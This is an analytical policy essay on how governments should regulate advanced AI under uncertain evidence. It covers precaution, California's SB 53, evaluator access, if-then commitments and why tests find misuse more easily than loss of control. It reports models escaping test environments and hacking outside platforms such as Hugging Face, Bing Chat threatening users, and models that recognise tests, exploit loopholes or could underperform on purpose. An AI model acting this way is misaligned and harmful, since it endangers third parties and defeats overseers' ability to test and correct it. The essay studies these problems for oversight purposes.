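People who favour early action often cite disasters that followed ignored warnings. Some of these examples support only the narrower point that governments should act on evidence they already have. In the 1960s, for instance, Congress already had the Surgeon General's finding on tobacco.

Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this success helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence, because each new model differs from earlier ones.

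The most systematic collection of late responses is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on hazards that governments might have tackled sooner. The first came out in January 2002, and the agency's news release, *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002), mentions the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer and the epidemic of "mad cow" disease. The agency counts only five of its 34 case studies as describing precautionary action, such as the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. The editors were looking for lessons from late action, so this count does not show that governments usually act too late.

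While preparing the first volume, they had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner made a more serious search for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works.

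They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence" that the risk was not there. They defined high confidence as 67 per cent or more.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
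| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count cannot support so strong a conclusion, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of regulations and four in 88 is therefore not an error rate. Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans", because it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. A mistaken rule could therefore stay in the "unsettled" group forever. The chapter does show that people who complain of false alarms are often wrong about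 them. For example, a book published in 1994 still treated the damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm.

The genuine false alarms could do harm. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but senior officials thought it would then take too long to distribute. About 40 million people had the injection, and no pandemic came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme.

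Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. Still, it shows that precaution is not always the safe choice. The rejected plan to store the vaccine also shows that a government can prepare for a danger without committing to the most drastic response.

### When every option carries a risk

The swine flu programme illustrates Sunstein's main objection to the strong form, that it leads "in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a government that must avoid every step that might cause serious harm cannot take any step. The rule could forbid a company from releasing a powerful AI model, because it might help terrorists, and also from withholding it, because it might help cure a disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

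The weak form avoids this problem because it forbids nothing. But a review of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma in which the weak form is empty and the strong form refutes itself. Sunstein agrees that the weak form is a truism but thinks it is still useful against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem.

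He also suggests giving the weak form some content by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Amodei proposes something similar for AI. Both approaches have the same drawback for loss of control, because the harm may occur before the evidence is strong enough to justify controls.

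A government can also look for a measure that reduces both risks. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form chemicals in the body that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American officials decided against a ban and instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, and the protection against botulism remained.

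### Remote catastrophes

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about alien invasion applies here too. If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has an answer, which Sunstein examines in a later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*. Gardiner starts with a choice between two options. The first brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, it makes sense to take the second. This choice follows maximin, a rule in decision theory that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Lawfare article recommends the same rule for AI.

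Gardiner would use maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they give up to avoid it. He adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out threats such as aliens. The signs that Bengio describes help to show that loss of control is a realistic threat, which does not require showing that it is likely.

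The condition about giving things up is harder to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He adds that a society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it followed maximin, it could spend so much on the first that it had nothing left for more ordinary disasters that were almost certain to happen. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. By that standard, extra safety testing is easy to defend, but a long halt to AI development needs a much stronger argument.

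Sunstein is nonetheless more sympathetic to precaution here than he was in 2003. He considers it reasonable to take "strong protective measures" when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. He also cautions that earlier writers applied the same reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he thinks now look badly out of date.

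### Rules that outlast their reasons

The third objection is that early rules preserve early mistakes. The American Enterprise Institute (2024), a think tank in Washington, argued that current AI regulations draw on precautionary frameworks designed for older "big data" systems and fit models like ChatGPT badly. It preferred rules for specific applications.

Hansen and Tickner reply that officials can catch over-regulation quickly, but their own cases only partly support this. The swine flu programme ended within nine months of Ford's decision. But in 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to treat canned bacon with radiation, which kills bacteria, after studies found ill effects in animals. They did not approve the treatment for spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe. Hansen and Tickner also report that American rule-making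 has become slower and more rigid since the 1970s, which presumably makes it harder to remove bad rules as well as to pass good ones.

They recommend that governments plan from the start to re-evaluate each rule. A legislature could do this for AI by passing a law that expires after a few years unless renewed. That would work well for a risk that researchers can measure in the meantime. But a law on loss of control might lapse simply because there was still no proof of the risk, even though its supporters had warned from the start that proof might come too late.

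## The case for rules that produce the missing evidence

Supporters of a third view of the evidence dilemma agree that nobody knows enough about the risks of advanced AI, but see this as a reason to legislate now, as long as the law makes companies test their models and record and report the results. They want such laws to expire unless legislators renew them. An expiring law works better if it also requires someone to collect the evidence legislators will need by the time it expires.

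Casper and colleagues argue at length for rules that would produce the missing evidence. They think much of it is missing because companies keep it to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes turned aggressive and even threatened users. Nobody was harmed. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so researchers elsewhere learned little. A report would have helped other developers without improving Microsoft's public image.

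### Process rules and substantive rules

The argument depends on the difference between process rules, such as duties to test, document or report, and substantive rules, which limit what developers may build or release. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it strengthens the case for process rules. Suppose a government makes developers register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The less the government knows about these models, the more it learns from the register. If the models turn out to be harmless, some companies will have filled in forms for nothing, a burden that Casper and colleagues consider "practically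 negligible" beside the possible harms.

Rules that produce evidence can also restrict developers. A duty to complete an outside assessment before release can delay the release, and a reporting duty with heavy penalties may deter a company from building the model at all. Opponents of SB 1047 feared something similar, although much of that bill concerned testing and safeguards. The case for these rules is strongest when they cost little to follow and leave the developer free to go ahead.

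### Fifteen objectives and a scorecard

Casper and his co-authors list fifteen objectives for governments. One is to set up institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems. Nine would require documentation. Developers would register their most advanced models, describe what the models are for, assess their risks, have an independent body assess those risks, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also report on how people use the models after release, and on their security, computing power and shutdown procedures.

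Two more objectives would let the public see redacted versions of the documents and regulators see full ones, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. This matters because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit. An engineer who reports a fault by email may be creating evidence against the employer. Where the law requires documentation and courts can compare it, having too little of it becomes a legal risk too. The last three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of serious incidents.

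In February 2025 they scored seven jurisdictions against the list.

| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (one only proposed) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

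The United States, Canada and Britain each earned a single point, for having a government AI institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare documents.

The largest change since then has come from American states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI now provides for outside evaluation.

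The US federal government has done more testing without passing a law. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and has added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the framework officials use to evaluate new models is largely secret, as the AI critic Gary Marcus complains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Secret tests may help officials make decisions, but outside scientists cannot check them.

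China shows that a score for rules on paper can be a poor guide to how much safety evidence companies publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases, and only nine models had them by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately or shown results to regulators.

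### California's version

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, was one of its two lead writers.

The California report, by Bommasani and others, starts from both halves of the dilemma. Powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Early government decisions can also shape a technology for decades, as they did with the internet. The report responds by widening what counts as evidence. It notes that evidence-based policy in medicine has often given priority to randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so the report would also accept modelling,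 simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make a system misbehave, which would let legislatures consider a risk before any harm has been recorded.

They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", though they do not endorse any bill. Companies would disclose more about their data, security, testing and effects on society. Outside researchers would have a safe harbour, or legal protection, for testing models. An adverse-event system would collect reports of harm after release, as drug regulators do for side effects. Existing agencies could often act on these reports without new powers.

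Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law does not require a fixed testing regime or a kill switch.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that companies must publish, and update every year, a framework covering how they manage risk, govern themselves and protect unreleased models from theft. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours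 if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers must also send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and must not make materially false statements about these risks or about whether they follow their own framework.

SB 53 covers at least seven of the fifteen objectives in some form, and it does not have to rank the risks. The legislature's findings, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" together. A disclosure law can treat loss of control the same way as biological weapons because it does not depend on proof of either.

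### The first year of SB 53

The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The legislature had worried about something close to this, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on harms such as death and serious injury. It can therefore exclude cases where a model breaks out and hacks another company without hurting anyone, even though an evidence-gathering law ought to catch early signs of this kind.

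OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose to report that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, which is how the public learned of these incidents. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for this but points out that nobody outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026).

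The public cannot see some of the evidence SB 53 collects, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials can pass them to other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a report on a security hole could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much the state has learned from the law. The law's protection for employees who speak up is also weaker than it looks. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for it.

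Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favourable. They describe SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the means to check. They call it a "critical first step" but also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California report, so he is partly assessing his own idea.

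### Evidence that outsiders can examine

A company's claims can be checked only if they are precise enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such claims barely exist for loss of control. Ajeya Cotra works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. She wrote in September 2026, when companies and researchers were discussing how outside evaluators might verify promises to slow down AI development. She thought they had put "the cart before the horse".

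Her reason is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests. Most claims about safety are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the field first has to produce much more evidence. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, as other scientists do, and publish as much of what they find as possible.

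She gives three reasons for publishing. Companies find it difficult to share detailed safety methods with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which now leave out too much to be useful. Outside scientists could also take part, and they would be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving faster. Finally, other scientists could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

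This approach has limits. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code, and Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. Evaluators also have an obvious interest in getting more work. But her argument exposes a weakness in SB 53, because a company can comply fully by publishing vague statements that nobody can test.

Companies have offered outsiders more access, and by September 2026 the heads of several had called for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against treating access as evidence, and considers how to make the results useful. An evaluator might spend months inside a company, ask only the questions the company has agreed to, and leave with findings that the company can edit. The public would then learn little beyond the fact that an evaluation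 had taken place.

The concern has some basis in how companies have run evaluations so far. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that most outside evaluators had been unable to examine developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge the safeguards on those systems.

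More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what would make such evaluations credible. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write and to disclose their methods, their findings and the access they had. They say AI companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to their findings. These are process rules for evaluators, and a legislature could adopt them without deciding how dangerous AI is.

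### If-then commitments

Even with better evidence, a government must still decide how to respond, and it may be slow to do so. An if-then commitment settles part of that decision in advance. The parties agree now on a burdensome measure that takes effect only if a test produces a stated result. The "blueprint" that Bommasani and his co-authors proposed in 2024 would have worked similarly. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely can accept such a commitment because they expect the measure never to take effect.

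One fear is that a chatbot will help novices make a biological weapon. In a hypothetical case, a legislature and developers agree on a trial in which 200 untrained people attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half use only the internet, and half also use the new model. If the success rate with the model is at least twice the rate without it, the developer has to add safeguards and may not release the model until outside testers have spent an agreed number of hours trying, and failing, to get dangerous help from it.

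Suppose 10 of the 100 people without the model succeed, and 24 of the 100 with it. The ratio is 2.4, so the developer has to delay the release and build the safeguards. It keeps working on them until the testers fail to get past them, and then it can release the model.

Even this simple trigger leaves the burden of proof unsettled. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.8. If the rule applies only when the government can be confident that the true ratio is above two, a result of 2.4 is not enough. If the developer has to show that the ratio is below two, it could fail even with a useless model, because with 10 successes in each group the interval still reaches 2.3. The commitment has to specify who must prove what and how large the trial must be, or the two sides will have the same dispute again when the results come in.

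Several companies have made voluntary commitments of roughly this form. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is part of a series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how member companies set thresholds for extreme risks and test whether models have reached them. But a company can change a voluntary threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026 an outside review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). SB 53 makes it risky for a company to lie about following its framework, but it can still rewrite the framework.

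California may go further. In November 2026 the Governor announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These powers would be conditional, but an if-then commitment also needs a stated test result. Without one, officials would have to decide during a crisis what counts as an emergency.

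### Burden and drift

Developers may object that fifteen sets of duties are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs far less than limits on what a company can build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This reply works for the largest companies, which are also the ones SB 53 mainly covers. It is weaker as a defense of the whole list, because registering a model only requires a form, while a serious outside evaluation takes time, money and access to confidential data. A legislature that applied the whole list to every small developer would impose a real burden on them.

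Another worry is that a reporting law is the first step towards much heavier rules. Casper and his co-authors accept that this happens, but argue that it would happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers. They think it would be "very precarious" to protect a democratic society from its own access to information.

California is already a test of this. Less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, which had no kill switch, his administration was recommending shutdown powers, state-set safety standards and compulsory independent testing. These are still recommendations, but companies that feared a move towards heavier rules were right to expect one. The governor's office justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The move therefore followed evidence, as Casper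 and his co-authors would hope, but SB 53's reporting duty played no part in making the best-known incident public.

### When the trigger is a bad test

An if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that test results often fail to carry over to ordinary use. A test can therefore trigger a burdensome measure unnecessarily or fail to trigger one that people need.

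The second error is worse for loss of control. Some models can tell when someone is testing them and behave more safely as a result. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a model that can do this and also deceive could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release. A commitment that takes effect only after bad behaviour in a test might then never be triggered, and it would make things worse by letting everybody believe that the danger was under control.

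Supporters can answer part of this objection. A commitment can use several triggers, including incidents outside the laboratory, and can set them well below the dangerous level. It can also require safeguards when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. This condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is what people who demand strong evidence before costly rules object to. If-then commitments therefore settle more of the argument about biological weapons, where a trial can measure how much a model helps people, than of the argument about loss of control.

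### Reports that change nothing

A law could produce a great deal of evidence that nobody acts on. Stephen Casper, the first author of the fifteen objectives, has since tested this with three co-authors in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on advanced models between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

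Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. The researchers classed 179 of them as significant risks and looked for a public response to each. They counted a response only if the company had documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. Governments showed some sign of taking up 40 of the 211 findings in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

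A company that fixed a problem quietly, or without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86 per cent figure does not mean that companies ignored that share of the warnings. But a fix that nobody can see is little use to a government trying to learn whether the system works, and the result gives some reason to doubt that publication alone will change behaviour.

Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and fix problems, and for someone to verify the fixes and follow up. A legislature could begin by requiring companies to answer every significant finding in public within a set time, even if only to disagree. This would be another low-burden process rule, but a company could comply and still change nothing, unless the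 legislature had also agreed in advance which findings would force it to act.

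## Why tests detect dangerous misuse more easily than loss of control

An if-then commitment works best for risks that testers are good at finding. They can test fairly directly whether a model helps novices make a weapon, but they may be unable to tell whether it would resist human control, even if the danger is real.

### What each test has to establish

When testing for misuse, the tester can assume harmful intent because criminals and terrorists already exist. The open question is how much an AI system would help them. The tester can measure capability by telling the model to do the harmful task or a safe imitation of it, or measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

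Loss of control requires four conditions, and a test of capability checks only the first. The system must be capable of doing harm. Because no person supplies the intent, the system must also have the propensity to do harm, meaning that it tends to do so when free to choose. It needs an opportunity, such as access to money or to other computers, and the people and programs that watch it must fail to stop it.

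The opportunity for loss of control depends largely on what customers do after the test. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, divide it into the setting where people use a system, the resources it can reach, and the permissions they give it. A developer testing a model before release cannot know all of these. Stix and her co-authors focus on them anyway, because they think researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. This focus is useful for reducing the risk, since a company can restrict a system's permissions without knowing what the system is inclined to do. It is less useful to a government that wants to know how large the risk is.

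Testers also lack an agreed definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only when there is no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues point out that the European code of practice does not require the loss to be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions and so could cover many ordinary faults. The same tester might therefore find loss of control every week under the bill's definition but none under the report's until the finding came too late to be useful.

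Finally, the systems that could defeat human oversight may not exist yet for anyone to test. Misuse tests go out of date too, but testers can often track a score as it rises from one model to the next. They would find it harder to plot a trend in a behaviour that might appear only once a system is capable enough to avoid being stopped.

### What a null result is worth

A null result means that a test or search found no sign of the risk. Its value depends on how likely the test or search was to find the risk if it was there.

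Suppose, for illustration, that a misuse risk and a loss-of-control risk each have a 10 per cent chance of being real. A laboratory tests for both, and each test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no danger. The misuse test detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time, and the loss-of-control test only 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 such risks of each kind, 100 would be real and 900 would not.

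| Out of 1,000 risks of each kind | Misuse test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks that the test misses | 20 | 90 |
| Unreal risks that the test correctly clears | 855 | 855 |
| All null results | 875 | 945 |
| Chance that the risk is real after a null result | 20 ÷ 875 = 2.3% | 90 ÷ 945 = 9.5% |
| Chance that the risk is real after an alarm | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% | 10 ÷ 55 = 18% |

An official could truthfully report "no evidence" for both misuse and loss of control, even though the estimated risk would have fallen to less than a quarter of the first estimate for misuse and barely changed for loss of control.

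Repeating the control test lowers the estimated risk so slowly that it would take 29 null results in a row to bring the loss-of-control risk down to the level that the misuse risk reached after one. Even that number assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the danger. A model that can recognise one test and behave well in it may do the same in all 29.

Another problem is that most alarms from the control test would be false. People who dismissed them would usually be right, so they might dismiss a real one too.

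Nobody knows the detection rate of a test for loss of control, because there is no confirmed case to try it on. Researchers can plant a hidden bad tendency in a model and see whether testers find it, but a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Uplift trials in biology have become much better tests since 2024. In that year the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some also with a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap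 at least as large as the one observed about 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI also ran a planning study in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students, and the small gains it found could also have been due to chance.

These studies tested whether people could write a plan, but not whether they could carry it out in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge successfully with real equipment.

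In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Assessors judged the results against fixed standards without knowing which group each person was in.

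Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a null result like those of 2024, but it comes from people doing the work, which makes it much more informative. It also came with signs of a small benefit. More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have done slight harm or more than doubled the success rate. (Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.)

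Only nine people finished the core tasks. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of a 6.6 per cent success rate more than half the time. Even the best public test of misuse was therefore less sensitive, on its main measure, than the misuse test in the example above.

The result also applied to models that were already old when it came out in February 2026. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The first analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials for one task. Only 29 of them had used a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21 per cent to as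 much as 41 per cent. Bad advice from the models had been part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

AI helps novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most half an hour for each question. The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Still, the gap is large, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two studies that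 uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

Later studies have mostly gone back to written plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had people with little training plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts marked the plans without knowing which planners had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks, so a well-designed misuse test can distinguish between dangers of the same general kind. The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller study before releasing its Beam model, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten novices with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3, planned how to reconstruct a virus. The company warns that the study is not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. Its laboratory trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage.

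According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, the shortage of laboratory trials is due less to money than to the difficulty of finding people who can run them and fitting long studies into commercial release schedules. GovAI proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking is easier to test than biology because the tester can build the whole target and see whether the model gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

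AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than the April range, and AISI had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

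The growth has also been steady enough to measure. By late May, AISI had found that models could complete longer and longer cyber tasks alone in its narrow test suite, with the length doubling every few months and the doubling getting faster.

A cyber range exercise is close to an ideal test of capability. The model either breaks in or doesn't, and testers can repeat the exercise and use the same range to distinguish models that can break in from those that can't. Testers supply the intent by giving the model the task, and they switch off its safeguards so that a refusal doesn't hide what it can do.

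### Models that recognise a test

To learn whether a model has harmful intent of its own, testers have to watch how it behaves when it is free to choose, rather than supply the intent themselves. The model may know that they are watching, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

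A driving test has the same weakness. It shows whether a candidate can park, but a candidate who keeps to the speed limit in front of the examiner may still speed when driving alone. Similarly, a model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake, but a model that behaves well in a test of propensity may do so only because it noticed the test.

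Evaluation awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. If a model blackmails a fictional executive in a contrived story, a sceptic can reply, perhaps correctly, that the model recognised the story as fiction and played along.

A model could fail a capability test on purpose, but testers can counter this by rewriting the instructions, providing better tools or training the model further until they are fairly sure they have seen its best performance. This process is called elicitation. Pushing a model to misbehave doesn't help in the same way, because it shows testers what the model does under pressure, not what it would do unprompted.

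Governments have so far agreed more about how to test capability. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first shared guidance from an international network of ten public testing bodies. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting capability. The network plans to cover agentic capabilities next, or how well AI systems can carry out tasks by themselves. That work is relevant to loss of control, but it still concerns what systems can do.

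Tests of both kinds are affected by the evaluation gap, which means that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system is in the world. Tests are usually tidier than real life, and people may use a model badly or find uses that no tester thought of. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often outscored novices working with AI help, so a model's own score would have overstated how much it helped people.

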